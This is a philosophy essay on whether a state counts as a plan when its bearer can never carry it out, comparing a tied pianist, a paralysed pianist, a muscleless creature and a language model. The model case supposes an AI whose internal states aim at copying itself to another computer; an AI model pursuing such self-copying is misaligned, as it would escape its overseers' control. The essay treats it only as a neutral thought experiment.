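# Can a state be a plan if its bearer could never carry it out?

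## What the question asks

In the philosophy of action, a plan is the mental state of being settled on doing something, usually with some of the steps worked out. An intention is the simplest form of plan. *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning* (Makowski 2016) contrasts someone who intends to drink a glass of wine, and may have nothing to work out, with someone who intends to go to Japan next month and has to check her schedule, book a hotel and buy tickets. Philosophers usually add that a plan guides what the person then does. The question is whether a state can still be a plan if the person lacks the capacity to carry it out and will never gain it.

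Suppose a concert pianist has decided to play a Schubert sonata this evening, but burglars break in and tie her to a chair two metres from the piano. Nothing is wrong with her hands or memory, and she will play if someone cuts the rope.

A colleague of hers made the same decision, and then an accident left his arms and legs permanently paralysed. He still knows the sonata, goes over the fingering of the slow movement in his head, and says he is going to play it. The example leaves open for now whether he believes his doctors.

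Now suppose a creature has never had any power to act. It has no muscles or voice, and its ancestors had none either. It does have sensations and thoughts, much like the Weather Watchers, a race of thinkers rooted in place that the philosopher Galen Strawson invented. It seems to have decided to move into the shade of a nearby rock.

The last case is a language model, a program that produces text one fragment at a time. Suppose researchers examine its internal states and find some that seem to aim at copying the program to another computer. The model has no network connection or access to files, and nobody who reads its text would do the copying for it.

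The *bearer* of a state is the person, creature or system that has it. The tied pianist is a bearer, and so is anyone who has decided to buy milk on the way home. *Execution* means that the bearer does what was planned, because of the plan and roughly in the way it lays down. You execute a plan to buy milk if you buy it because you had decided to, at the shop you had in mind.

Two examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) show why that definition needs both qualifications. If someone intends to skip breakfast but skips it because he forgets about it, he does what he intended, but his intention didn't cause him to do it. If someone intends to shake as a signal to an accomplice, he may become so nervous at having this intention that he shakes. His intention then causes the shaking, but in the wrong way. So if a friend puts on a recording of the sonata, the paralysed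 pianist may hear what he wanted to, but he has not executed a plan to play it.

### Having a recipe and being settled

A crime novelist can have a detailed plan for robbing a bank without intending to rob one. Saying that someone preparing a robbery has a plan means something different. In *A Model of Plan Inference That Distinguishes Between the Beliefs of Actors and Observers* (1986), the computer scientist Pollack adopts the philosopher Michael Bratman's remark that talk of someone's plan can refer either to an abstract structure, roughly a function from circumstances to actions, or to a state of mind that one would naturally describe using such a structure.

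The novelist has a *recipe*. *Collaborative plans for complex group action* (Grosz and Kraus, 1996) defines a recipe as a specification of a group of actions such that doing them, under the right constraints, amounts to doing the thing in question. A recipe can exist on paper without anyone having a plan. In one of the paper's examples, a bicycle comes in a box with assembly instructions, and those instructions are a recipe even if nobody ever opens the box. Kate, who buys the bicycle, can form a plan to build it with very little knowledge of the recipe, as long as she knows where to look up the steps.

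Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, build this distinction into a design for an artificial agent. The agent's "plan library" holds recipes, and might be seen as the subset of its beliefs about which actions would produce which effects. The plans it has adopted are stored separately, and only these are called "plans". That usage suits this question, because nobody disputes that a recipe can be held by someone who could never carry it out. The paralysed pianist knows how the sonata goes. A language model may be able to list the steps for copying a program to another computer, just as a manual can.

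A *wish* is a pro-attitude (an attitude of favouring some outcome) that does not include being settled on bringing the outcome about. Someone can wish for decades that she could see Japan without having to do anything about it. One can also wish for the rain to stop, or wish to have been born in another century, without being expected to have a way to bring it about. Makowski's traveller, by contrast, intends to go next month and has committed herself to a course of action. She may reopen the question if she learns something new or comes to want something else, but until then she treats it as closed.

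Someone who denies that the paralysed pianist has a plan can still accept that he has the recipe, in fine detail, and badly wants to play. Together, the recipe and the wish could look exactly like a plan from the outside, and perhaps feel like one to him. The disagreement is over whether he is also settled on playing.

Intending *to* do something is easy to confuse with intending *that* something be the case, a distinction Grosz and Kraus draw. In their kitchen example, Dan makes the main course and Kate the appetizer, and Dan intends that Kate be able to make hers. They point out that an agent can intend that an outcome occur without intending to achieve it himself, since he may be incapable of any action that would achieve it. The paralysed pianist could intend that an audience hear the sonata tonight, and he could ask a student to play it. That would be an ordinary plan he can carry out,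 whereas the hard case is his intending to play the sonata himself.

### The two arguments

The argument against such plans is short.

1. A plan is a state that guides its bearer's action.
2. A state that its bearer could never act on guides no action.
3. So a state that its bearer could never act on is not a plan.

Premise 1 has considerable support. One account described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats an intention as a representation that is such as to guide and control what it represents. Guidance is also the obvious answer to the question of what a wish lacks.

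But premise 1, read strictly, is too strong. If a reviewer intends to write a book review but dies before she opens the book, her intention never guided anything. The philosopher Donald Davidson called this "pure intending" and came to accept it as a real state that can't be reduced to action, and most later writers have followed him. George Wilson, for one, denied that pure intending is possible. He held that the reviewer must already be doing something with the review in mind, even if only keeping track of her opportunities to write it. But anyone who sides with Davidson has to weaken the premise, so that a plan is a state *fit* to guide action, whether or not it ever does.

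The second premise must then change to say that a state its bearer could never act on is not even fit to guide action. The original wording was close to a truism, but anyone defending the conclusion has to argue for the new wording.

On the other side stands an argument from ordinary failure.

4. People settle on doing things that they turn out to be unable to do.
5. Their failure does not show that they had no plan.
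6. So a bearer's inability to execute a state does not, by itself, show that the state is not a plan.

Premise 5 fits the way people talk about much smaller failures. Bratman remarks in *Two Faces of Intention* that intending to start one's car does not guarantee that one starts it, and nobody concludes from a flat battery that the driver did not intend to start the car. Pollack goes further and describes a whole plan that cannot be carried out. She imagines planning to find out how her friend Kathy is feeling by looking up the hospital's number, calling, asking for Kathy's room and then asking her, when Kathy has already gone home. Pollack counts this as a plan because it meets the six conditions in her definition. The planner believes that she can execute each act, that the acts together will achieve the goal, and that each act plays a role in the plan; she also intends each act, intends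 the whole set as a way of reaching the goal, and intends each act to play its role. None of the conditions requires that she can in fact carry out the acts. If one of the beliefs is false and one of the intentions is unrealizable as a result, Pollack calls the plan invalid, but still counts it as a plan.

In the hospital case, the planner can at least dial and ask. A harder case comes from Pollack's work on a program that answered questions about computer mail. A user wants to stop Tom from reading his mail file, and asks how to set the file's permissions so that only faculty can read it. In one version, the system has no such setting. The user has planned something that nobody could do on that machine, and the helpful answer is to tell him so and suggest a protected directory.

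Another case is a walker who intends to go home by the shortest possible route but has taken a wrong turn. He can no longer do what he intends, yet he keeps walking, and it is hard to explain what his steps are aimed at without mentioning that intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this as an objection to the theory that intending to do something just is being on the way to doing it, but the case also bears on the present question.

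This case shows a gap between the argument against such plans and the conclusion people may want from it. The walker cannot *execute* his plan, but he *acts on* it with every step. Premise 2 concerns only states that a bearer could never act on, so it does not apply to him or to the user at the keyboard hunting for the right command. It may not apply to the paralysed pianist either, since he cannot play but can ask someone to tune the piano and argue with the hall about the date. Of the four bearers, premise 2 best fits the creature without muscles or voice. The language model is harder to place because it produces text, and whether that could count as acting on the state depends on what the state is and what the text does.

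The argument from failure also has gaps. Its planners are all mistaken about something. The mail user will drop his plan if he is told that the setting does not exist, and Bratman and colleagues likewise expect an agent to give up a plan once it believes it can no longer carry it out. Davidson held that one cannot intend what one believes to be impossible, and the Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* describes some belief condition on intending as widely accepted. On Pollack's definition, a paralysed pianist who fully believes his doctors has no plan to play, because of his belief rather than his paralysis. The planners in these examples can also do thousands of other things. Getting from a man who cannot find a file setting to a creature that never moved at all takes a further step, which 6 does not supply. The fact that inability does not rule out a plan is no evidence that the creature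 has one.

### Where the premises can give way

Premise 2 must first specify what kind of incapacity "could never" means. The phrase fits the paralysed pianist but not the tied one, who has the general ability to play and lacks only the opportunity. A bearer's beliefs about its own abilities matter to premise 4, since a person who is certain that she cannot do something may be unable to decide to do it.

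Premise 2 is also open to another objection. A state might direct its bearer's reasoning, by raising some questions and closing others, without any bodily movement. If steering thought is enough for guidance, such a state does guide something, so we have to look at what it does in the bearer's thinking. Premise 1 can be challenged by asking whether a plan must be able to lead to outward action. Asking what the state is *for* suggests replacing that premise with the claim that a plan is a state whose function is to guide action. Things can have functions they never perform, so 3 would no longer follow. Premise 5 would also make more sense, since calling a plan a failure assumes it was supposed to achieve something.

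The choice between these readings matters in practice because plans support predictions that wishes do not. Beliefs, desires and similar attitudes are central to how people explain and predict one another, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*. *Planning theory of acting together* gives the example of someone who plans to visit a sister in Boston next month. We can expect this traveller to buy an airline ticket, and not to buy one to Paris. If we knew only that the traveller would love to see the sister, we could expect neither. If the tied pianist has a plan, she will probably start on the knots when the burglars leave the room. If the paralysed pianist has one, he should go to the keyboard without a fresh decision once a treatment restores his hands, whereas a man with only a wish would still have to make up his mind. The creature has no outward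 behaviour to predict, so anyone who says that it has a plan must find some other difference between its plan and a wish.

Attributing a plan can also make sense of behaviour that would otherwise look pointless. Pollack contrasts two callers who want to talk to Kathy. To reach her, one asks for the number of a hospital that she has left, and the other asks how to stand on his head. An observer can see what the first caller has in mind and correct him, but in most settings the only reasonable reply to the second is "Huh?" An observer who refused to recognise plans that cannot succeed would have to treat both callers alike.

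For the language model, the answer matters mostly if its situation changes, for example if somebody later gives it a network connection. If the state that researchers found is a recipe, one would expect the copying steps to appear when a user asks for them. If it is a plan, the model might start copying without being asked. In the architecture that Bratman and colleagues designed, an engineer could tell a recipe from a plan by checking which store held it. A language model's internal states are produced by training and have no such labels, so the attribution has to rest on other evidence. A verdict of "no plan" would not show that the model has no goals, since *Planning theory of acting together* states that not all goal-directed agents are planning agents.

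## Finding out what kind of incapacity it is

The argument against unexecutable plans depends on the phrase "could never act on", which doesn't specify what "could" means. The tied-up pianist can't play tonight, but anyone who knows her would say she can play the piano.

### General and specific ability

A *general ability* is what a bearer can do by its make-up and training, whether or not it has the chance now. A *specific ability* is what it can do in its present circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) illustrates the difference with a trained tennis player. She has the specific ability to serve when she is at the service line with a racquet and a ball, but only the general ability when she is miles from any court without a racquet. The tied pianist likewise has the general ability to play, but her present circumstances prevent her from using it, so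 her case is one of *momentary impossibility*.

The legal philosopher A. M. Honoré drew a similar distinction in 1964 by looking at how people use "can". A typist who claims that she can type sixty words a minute means that she normally succeeds when she tries. When "can" concerns a single occasion, Honoré thought that someone who tried could do it if they succeeded and could not if they failed. *Agents’ Abilities* (Jaster 2020) discusses both uses and cites J. L. Austin's lecture "Ifs and Cans" (1956), in which Austin says that if a golfer holes a putt, it follows in ordinary English that he had the ability to do it. On Jaster's reading, Austin's "all-in" sense of ability combines a general ability with an opportunity to use it.

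Anthony Kenny objected that a hopeless darts player may hit the bull once in his life without having the ability to hit it. Kenny and Austin need not disagree about much, since the player could hit the bull on that occasion and still lack the general ability to do so.

In *Agents' abilities*, Mele (2003) distinguishes three levels of ability: a simple ability to do something, an ability to do it intentionally, and a more reliable ability of the kind associated with promising to do it. Someone who rolls a six with a fair die was able to roll a six in the simple sense, but had no control over the result. The simple sense is too weak for plans, because carrying out a plan requires doing the thing because of the plan. If a spasm in the paralysed pianist's arm struck the right opening chord, that would not show any relevant ability.

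A specific ability can be missing for different reasons. A pianist who is tied up lacks an opportunity to play, because what stops her is outside her. A pianist with a cramp has a piano in front of her and a general ability to play it, but her own condition blocks that ability. Philosophers call such an obstacle a *mask*. The distinction between lacking an opportunity and having a masked ability isn't sharp, and Jaster thinks it unclear whether a broken leg deprives someone of an opportunity or only prevents her from taking one.

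A blocked ability differs from a lost one in how long the obstacle lasts. Jaster ties general abilities to features that an agent keeps through great changes of circumstance. A cramp may pass by the second movement, but the paralysed pianist would still be paralysed in any concert hall. He therefore has a *general incapacity*, meaning that he lacks the general ability to play. So does an adult who has never touched a piano, although she could take lessons.

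Sometimes every member of a kind lacks an ability. No human can fly faster than light, and none of the muscleless creature's ancestors could move. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes some theories of disability on which a person is disabled if she lacks an ability that others in her reference class ordinarily have. By that standard, the pianist is disabled and the creature isn't. This distinction doesn't change what either can do, but it may bear on whether a state like the creature's was ever supposed to produce movement.

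*Total incapacity*, the lack of a general ability for any outward action, is much rarer than general incapacity for one act. David Lewis's posthumously published analysis of ability helps to show why. Roughly, a person can do A if doing some basic action B would constitute doing A and nothing prevents them from doing B. A basic action, such as moving a finger, is one you don't do by means of another. Playing a sonata consists of thousands of finger movements, and the paralysed pianist has lost them all. But he can still move his lips, and in the right setting that amounts to ordering a taxi or cancelling a concert. The creature can't perform any basic outward action, so it can't perform any other outward action either.

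### Trying, intending and succeeding

A natural way to test whether someone can do something is to ask what would happen if she tried. The simple conditional analysis turns this test into a definition: S can do A if and only if S would do A if S tried to. Versions of it go back to Hume. It gets many everyday cases right, but it seems to fail when a good golfer tries to make an easy putt and misses, because she presumably had the ability to make it. Defenders can reply that they are defining specific ability and that the golfer lacked it on this occasion.

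That reply doesn't help with an example that Keith Lehrer gave in 1968. Someone offers him a bowl of small red sugar balls, but he has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. It is true that if he chose to take one, he would, but he can't bring himself to choose it, so he is unable to take one.

Jaster gives a starker case, a patient in a coma, and explains why the analysis fails. To find out what would happen if the patient tried to raise her arm, we consider situations in which she does try and which are otherwise as similar as possible to the actual one. A person in a coma can't try, so in those situations she is awake and her arm goes up. The analysis therefore counts her as able to raise her arm, because the situations it uses leave out the coma that makes her unable. The creature without muscles raises the same problem if nothing counts as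 trying to move without some muscle to try with. The nearest situation in which the creature tries is then one in which it has muscles, so a defender of the analysis has to say that a creature that has never moved is able to move.

On Jaster's success view, an agent has the ability to do A if and only if she does A in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to do A. Her success rate is P/I, where I is the number of relevant situations in which she intends to do A and P is the number of those in which she does it.

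For Jaster, an ability consists in an agent's success rate across possible situations, and her track record in actual attempts is evidence about that rate. Mele (2023), in *On being able to intend*, mentions that Steph Curry had made almost 91 per cent of more than 3,500 free throws, and that Wilt Chamberlain made 51.1 per cent of nearly 12,000. On Jaster's view, figures like these are evidence of each player's ability, but someone can also have an ability that she never uses.

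The required proportion varies with context. A darts player who hits the bull once in a hundred throws doesn't usually count as able to hit it, though in some conversations he might. The quality of a performance can matter too. Jaster sketches a combined score, (m × R) + (n × A), where R is reliability, A is the quality of the performances, and m and n are the importance of each in the context. A pianist whose hands are slowly recovering could raise her score for months without regaining the ability on any particular day. If she never succeeds at all, her score is zero whatever the values of m and n.

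If we hold the patient's coma fixed, she intends nothing in any relevant situation, so I is 0 and the rate P/I is undefined. Jaster concludes that she lacks the ability because the definition requires a sufficient proportion and she doesn't have one.

The success view presupposes that an agent can intend to do something she is unable to do, at least in milder cases than the paralysed pianist's. At its most specific, Jaster's test holds every fact fixed, which leaves only the actual situation, and an agent who intends and fails in it lacked the ability. If intending required that ability, nobody would ever fail at what she intended, and success rates would be either 100 per cent or undefined. Intending doesn't require general ability either, since a weak darts player aims at the bull a hundred times without having the general ability to hit it. The view may therefore seem to support the pianist's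 plan, because if he fails in all of a hundred situations in which he intends to play, he intends to do something he is unable to do.

But the success view does not require that anyone can intend what is entirely beyond him. A critic who insists that the paralysed pianist cannot intend to play will say that I is zero, while the pianist's defender will say that I is a hundred and P is zero. Both will conclude that he is unable to play, so the success view doesn't settle whether he can intend to. Even if the defender is right about the hundred situations, they may have to be ones in which the pianist hasn't yet heard the diagnosis or doesn't believe it. Jaster also counts only intentions to act right away, because people can give up an intention about the future before its time comes, whereas most plans are about later.

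An account of being able to *intend* is missing. Jaster leaves this open at the end of her book, though she is sympathetic to the idea that someone is able to intend to do A if she intends it in a sufficient proportion of the relevant situations in which she has an overriding reason to intend it. In a 2023 article, Mele develops an alternative within her framework. He distinguishes intentions that people form by deciding from those they acquire without a decision, and argues that both general and specific abilities to acquire either kind can come in degrees.

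Lehrer's candy case and the paralysed pianist may then be opposites. The man with the aversion would succeed if he had the intention, but he can't form it. The pianist can't succeed even if he has the intention, and it is still unclear whether he can form it. To apply Jaster's suggestion, we would ask whether he would intend to play if he had an overriding reason to intend it. The answer probably depends on what he believes about his arms.

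### What one holds fixed

Saying that the paralysed pianist couldn't play in any circumstance means little by itself, as an invented example shows. Another pianist is both tied up and permanently paralysed by nerve damage. Each row of the table covers 100 possible situations in which she intends to play.

| Held fixed in all 100 situations | Allowed to vary | Situations in which she plays |
|---|---|---|
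| Her training | The ropes and the nerve damage | 95 |
| Her training and the ropes | The nerve damage | 0 |
| Her training and the nerve damage | The ropes | 0 |

In the first row, ropes and nerve damage are about as rare as they are for other pianists. One burglary, one injury and three lapses of memory would explain the five failures. "She can't play in any circumstance" is true only of the other two rows, but a listener can't tell from the phrase which row the speaker means.

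Jaster makes this explicit with an idea from the linguist Angelika Kratzer, that people have abilities *in view of* certain facts, which stay the same across all the relevant situations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Jane, whose bike has been stolen. She can ride a bike in view of her legs and sense of balance, but not in view of the theft. The Encyclopedia also reports a worry that it would be strange if what Jane is able to do depended on what other people are interested in. One can answer that their interests only settle which rate they are talking about. Whether Jane would succeed in a given set of situations does not depend on anyone's interests.

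Whether a bearer "could never act on" a state depends on what we hold fixed. If we hold everything fixed, the claim applies to every ordinary failure, and a driver with a flat battery is unable to start the car in the same sense as someone who has never had hands. If we hold only the laws of nature fixed, it applies to almost nobody, because a sufficiently good surgeon might give even the creature muscles. It is more useful to hold the bearer's lasting make-up fixed and let passing circumstances vary. Nerve damage then counts as an incapacity of the relevant kind, but being tied up with ropes does not. The table does not show this difference, because both cases have a zero.

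A lasting feature can lie outside the body. The ability to baptise, as Jaster points out, depends on the social practices in which a person lives, and the ability to impress John depends a good deal on John. If someone has had the same equipment or the same assistant for twenty years, there is a case for holding them fixed too. People can also reasonably disagree about severe conditions that may be temporary. Jaster allows that a world-famous juggler in a coma can still juggle in one good sense but can't in another, equally good one.

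### Repair, tools and helpers

Repair changes the person's make-up, which we had been holding fixed. An operation that restored the paralysed pianist's nerves would give him an ability he lacks today, as lessons do for a beginner. So it matters when he means to play. Mele's definition of a specific ability, which Jaster quotes, covers the ability to act at a specified later time as well as immediately. If the operation is due in March and usually works, he can plan a June recital in the ordinary way. He isn't in that position merely because medicine might one day find a treatment.

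With a prosthesis, "he can play with mechanical hands" may mean several things. Jaster discusses a similar sentence, "Fred can run a marathon in hot weather", said on a cold day. It may mean that Fred *would* have the ability if the weather were hot, which does not imply that he has it today. It may mean that he already has the ability to do a particular type of action, running-a-marathon-in-hot-weather. Or it may mean that he already has the ability to run a marathon when the weather is hot, which is the natural reading if someone has just said that Frieda can run a marathon and the reply is that Fred can do it even in the heat.

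If nobody has ever built mechanical hands good enough to play Schubert, then at most the pianist *would* be able to play if he had them. But if he has trained with a pair for years and they are at the workshop tonight, he already has the ability and lacks only the opportunity, like the tennis player without her racquet. On this way of drawing the line, a prosthesis counts if the bearer, as he is now, could use it. It would be odd to require that he play without any equipment, since every pianist needs a piano.

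An ability may still depend on one particular tool. Jaster imagines a child holding a firecracker and a lighter that is unusually easy to use. She can light the firecracker with that lighter, but she can't work most lighters and so has no general ability to light firecrackers. If somebody swapped the lighter for an ordinary one, she could no longer light the firecracker, although nothing about her had changed.

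When someone else helps, we also have to ask whose action it is. If the paralysed pianist plans for an audience to hear the sonata, a student can carry out that plan by performing it, but she can't carry out a plan for him to play it himself, however well she follows his fingering. An organist whose assistant pulls out the stops is an intermediate case. The organist still counts as playing the piece, because the assistant follows the organist's directions and the organist plays the notes.

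The creature without muscles also cannot give directions. If a passing animal happened to push it into the shade, the creature would get what it wanted by luck. It would not be luck if a helper detected the creature's state and responded to it. Brain-computer interfaces do something similar for people who cannot move. Similarly, what a language model can do depends on which tools its operators connect to it.

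### Knowing how without being able

A pianist who has lost both arms can still tell a student which finger to use in an awkward bar and why the obvious choice leads to trouble four notes later. So it would be strange to say she no longer knows how to play the piece.

Gilbert Ryle is usually associated with the view that knowing how to do something is just having the ability to do it. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson rejected this in 2001. They held that a person knows how to do something when she knows, of some way of doing it, that it is a way for her to do it. This is knowledge of a fact, which she can keep even if she loses her arms in an accident. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example, adapted from theirs, of a retired ski instructor who can no longer get down a slope but still seems to know how to ski, and can teach it.

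Philosophers who think that know-how requires ability can reply that the instructor may still be able to ski, if being able to ski only means that one would succeed in some relevant set of circumstances, which need not be the actual ones. Whether someone counts as able then depends, again, on what is held fixed. The pianist without arms is "able" to play if we consider circumstances in which she still has them. In 2024, David Boylan proposed that claims about know-how themselves have two readings, and that ability follows from only one of them.

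Detailed knowledge can outlast the general ability to use it, so the paralysed pianist's recipe, however exact, is no evidence that he is able to play. On Stanley and Williamson's account, the creature without muscles can't even know how to move into the shade, because no way of moving is a way for it to move. It may want to be in the shade and know that the shade is cool, but it has no steps to rehearse. A language model that can list the steps for copying a program may have described only a way for a system administrator to do it.

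### A checklist

Four questions sort most cases.

1. What exactly does the bearer supposedly plan to do, and when?
2. If one holds its lasting make-up fixed and lets passing circumstances vary, would it succeed in a fair share of the situations in which it intended to do that?
3. If not, did it lose the ability, never acquire it, or belong to a kind that has never had it?
4. Which other outward acts can it perform, and could it use them to direct a tool or a helper?

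The language model's result remains undecided because the example leaves out whether the model could usually copy itself if it had a network connection and access to files. If it could, it resembles the tennis player without a racquet. If it would still get lost halfway through the job, that is a bigger obstacle than the missing connection.

| Bearer and act | Success with lasting make-up fixed | Why it can't act now | Other outward acts | Result |
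|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tied pianist: play the sonata this evening | Yes, in most situations | No opportunity | Speaking, working at the knots | Momentary impossibility |
| Paralysed pianist: play the sonata himself | None | He lost the ability | Speaking, and so directing helpers | General incapacity for this act, not total incapacity |
| Creature without muscles or voice: move into the shade | None | Neither it nor its ancestors ever had the ability | None | Total incapacity |
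| Language model: copy itself to another computer | Unknown until one knows how it would do with a connection and file access | No opportunity, and perhaps no ability either | Producing text, though no reader will do the copying | Momentary impossibility or general incapacity for this act |

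## Asking what the bearer believes it can do

The paralysed pianist has lost the ability to play, but he may not know it. Suppose nobody has told him the diagnosis on the morning after the accident, and he assumes the numbness will wear off by evening. He says he is going to play the sonata. In the afternoon a doctor shows him the scans, and he believes her. Only his belief about what he can do has changed since the morning, because his arms are in the same state.

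People also underestimate what they can do. Ludwig (1995), in *Trying the Impossible*, imagines being a sedentary office worker who has never played softball and is sure that he can't hit a ball more than 50 metres. A friend keeps insisting that he could if he tried. Fed up, he swings hard to prove the friend wrong, and the ball goes 55 metres. He can do it again, so the hit was not a fluke.

| | Believes that he or she can | Believes that he or she can't |
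|---|---|---|
| Has the general ability | An uninjured pianist sitting down to play | The office worker before his swing |
| Lacks the general ability | The paralysed pianist at breakfast | The paralysed pianist at supper |

The left-hand column is fairly uncontroversial. The pianist at breakfast intends to play, just as the driver with the flat battery intended to start her car. Philosophers disagree about the right-hand column. Those who think belief limits intention would say that neither the office worker nor the pianist at supper can intend the act, even though the office worker could easily do it.

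### Wishing and choosing

The idea that belief limits intention is at least as old as Aristotle. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he observes that people can wish for impossible things, such as never dying, but can't choose them, and that anyone who claimed to choose them would seem foolish. People can also wish for things they couldn't bring about themselves, such as a particular actor winning a prize. For Aristotle, choice comes at the end of deliberation, in which a person works back from a goal to something he can do himself. If a step needs money and he has no way to raise it, he gives up. The pianist at supper could work back from the sonata to its opening chord, and from the chord to moving his right hand, but he would have to stop there.

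Kant draws a similar line in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797). He calls a desire a choice if the person is conscious of being able to bring about its object by acting, and a wish if not. On this definition, the pianist's desire is a choice at breakfast but only a wish at supper. Kant can't have meant that people must be certain of their powers before they use them. In a footnote to the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), he remarks that most of our powers would then go unused, because we usually find out what we can do only by trying. A patient learning to walk again, for example, has to try each day to find out what she can do.

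### How sure one has to be

Modern philosophers have tried to say exactly how much confidence an intention requires. Paul Grice thought that, in the strict sense of "intend", someone intends to do a thing only if he is sure that he will do it. In *Intending is Believing*, Marušić and Schwenkler go further and argue that intending to do something just is believing, on the basis of one's practical reasoning, that one will do it. Robert Audi required only a belief that one probably will do it.

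Mele (1992), in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, discusses a weaker condition, under which nobody can intend to do something while believing that he won't, or probably won't, do it, though he needn't have any confidence that he will. Davidson's condition is weaker still, since it rules out only intending what the agent believes to be impossible.

Davidson tested the more demanding conditions on a man making carbon copies. The man puts carbon paper between blank sheets and presses hard as he writes on the top one. He wants ten legible copies but has no confidence that the pressure is reaching the tenth. If all ten come out legible, Davidson says, he certainly produced them intentionally. It is natural to add that he intended to produce them, and he did so without believing that he would.

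A critic can resist that addition. Davidson admits that his example concerns someone already acting, though he finds it hard to imagine that an intention about the future would be different. Bratman denies that a person who does something intentionally must have intended to do exactly that. A defender of Grice might therefore say that the man making the copies intends only to press hard, or to *try* to make ten copies. Davidson thinks this sounds wrong, since we would more naturally say that the man is trying to make ten copies and intends to make them.

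Grice had another way to protect his condition. He imagined a man who says he intends to go to a concert on Tuesday, then mentions that he may be in prison by then. Grice thought the man should have said he intended to go *if* he was not in prison. Davidson replied that other things could stop the man too, and that no finite list of provisos would cover them all. To cover everything, the man would have to say "I intend to go if nothing prevents me", from which the listener would learn almost nothing.

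The pianist at supper might also say that he intends to play if his hands recover. Davidson accepted some conditional intentions, such as a guest's intention to leave a party early if the music is too loud, but in that case the condition is a reason to act. Working hands are not a reason to play Schubert, so by that standard the pianist's condition is a mere "if I can", which adds nothing. This standard seems too strict, because a musician who keeps a date free in case an operation succeeds has settled what to do if it does. But, like the June recital, that is a plan for a time when he can play.

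Davidson's main objection to equating intention with belief is that a reason to do something need not be evidence that one will do it. A sailor who sees a squall coming intends to reef the mainsail because that will keep the boat from capsizing. This gives her a reason to reef the sail, but it isn't evidence that she will. Marušić and Schwenkler can answer that they mean a special sort of belief, one that practical reasoning makes rational. On their view, if the pianist at supper still intends to play, he believes both that he will play and that he can't. Those beliefs conflict, but people sometimes hold conflicting beliefs. So equating intention with belief implies that his plan is irrational, but showing that it is impossible would take a further premise.

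Suppose the copier has no opinion about his chances, a partly paralysed pianist gives herself one chance in five of playing by June, and the creature without muscles has never considered what it can do. The table shows whether each condition allows each bearer to have the intention in question.

| Condition | Copier | One-in-five pianist | Pianist at supper | Creature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grice: is sure of doing it | No | No | No | No |
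| Audi: believes that it is probable | No | No | No | No |
| Mele: doesn't believe that it is improbable | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Davidson: doesn't believe that it is impossible | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Passing Mele's and Davidson's conditions means only that they don't rule out a plan. It is very weak evidence that there is one, because a bearer can pass by having no beliefs about what it can do. The creature passes for this reason, and a newborn baby would too. A language model could also pass if nothing inside it represented whether it had a network connection.

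Mele's condition looks too strict for the pianist who gives herself a one-in-five chance. She may do her exercises every day, turn down other work for June and choose the programme. It is hard to say what a more optimistic patient has, besides optimism, that she lacks.

### The toxin puzzle

Someone may also be unable to intend something she knows she can do. In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagines that a billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will detect whether you have the intention. If you do, the money will be in your account by ten in the morning, and you may keep it even if you then decide not to drink the toxin.

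The million is harder to get than it seems, because by tomorrow afternoon you will either have it or not, and drinking can't affect which. You will have no reason to drink and a good reason not to. If you plan tonight to change your mind in the morning, you don't intend to drink. The contract also forbids tricks such as hiring a hypnotist to implant the intention or a hitman to kill you if you don't drink.

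Kavka stresses that the act is "well within your power". You know you can drink, like the uninjured pianist at her keyboard, yet you can't form the intention to, or can do so only with extreme difficulty. So being unable to intend an act doesn't show that someone is unable to do it. Kavka explains that intentions are dispositions to act that rest on reasons for acting, whereas the million dollars is a reason only for intending.

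Mele offers the belief condition as part of a different explanation, and imagines a man, Ted, who might win the money. An evil genius makes sure that Ted drinks any non-lethal toxin near him. Ted has no more reason to drink than anyone else, but he is confident that he will, so he thinks he might as well intend to. If he succeeds, a person can intend an act without having a reason to do it, and the rest of us fail partly because we are confident that we won't drink. But Ted expects the genius to make him drink by accident, as usual, and wonders whether he can intend something that he believes he won't do intentionally.

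These explanations give different results for the pianist at supper. He has plenty of reason to play, so Kavka's account does not obviously prevent him from intending to, unless people cannot have reasons to do what they are unable to do. The belief condition does prevent it, because he is sure that he won't play.

### Intending what one believes impossible

Some philosophers think people can intend what they believe to be impossible, and they rely mostly on examples. *Impossible Intentions*, by Buckwalter, Rose and Turri, collects several. In Thalberg's *Intending the impossible* (1962), a lifeguard tries to revive a swimmer he is wrongly convinced has drowned. In an example by Ludwig, a man's car is blocking in an angry neighbour, and he tries to start it to pacify the neighbour although the battery is dead. Elizabeth Anscombe described a torture victim who is as certain as possible that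 he will break down and is still determined not to.

Anscombe's victim is a problem for Grice, Audi and Mele because he is sure he will fail. He is less clearly a problem for Davidson, because someone can be certain he will break down without thinking it impossible to hold out, just as a smoker can be sure she will light another cigarette today and still think it possible not to.

The man with the dead battery does believe that he can't start the car, but he turns the key for an unusual reason, which is to calm his neighbour. A visible effort may do that whether or not the car starts. The office worker with the softball bat has even less interest in success, since a long hit would prove his friend right. Ludwig says that both examples rely on reasons for trying that have nothing to do with the chance of succeeding.

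Ludwig's best example, which doesn't have this feature, comes from "The Ledge", a short story by Lawrence Sargent Hall. A fisherman takes his son and nephew duck hunting on a rock off the coast of Maine. Their skiff drifts away, and the rising tide will soon cover the rock. The fisherman wedges his feet into a crevice and takes his son on his shoulders, meaning to hold him there "if need be, through a thousand tides". On Ludwig's reading, the fisherman knows they will both drown and is trying to save the boy anyway. Ludwig says he would be foolish, not heroic, if he thought he could succeed.

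Hugh McCann's account of intention fits the fisherman well. For McCann, an intention is a "settled objective", which means that the agent has committed herself to a goal, the goal guides her deliberation, and in the normal case she will eventually act to achieve it. None of this requires her to believe that she will succeed. The words "in the normal case" also leave some room for the pianist at supper, who might be committed to playing but never get to act on it. But the goal must still guide his deliberation. The fisherman can think about where to put his feet, while it is less clear what the pianist can think about once he accepts that he has no way to reach the keyboard.

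### Adams's objection and Ludwig's answer

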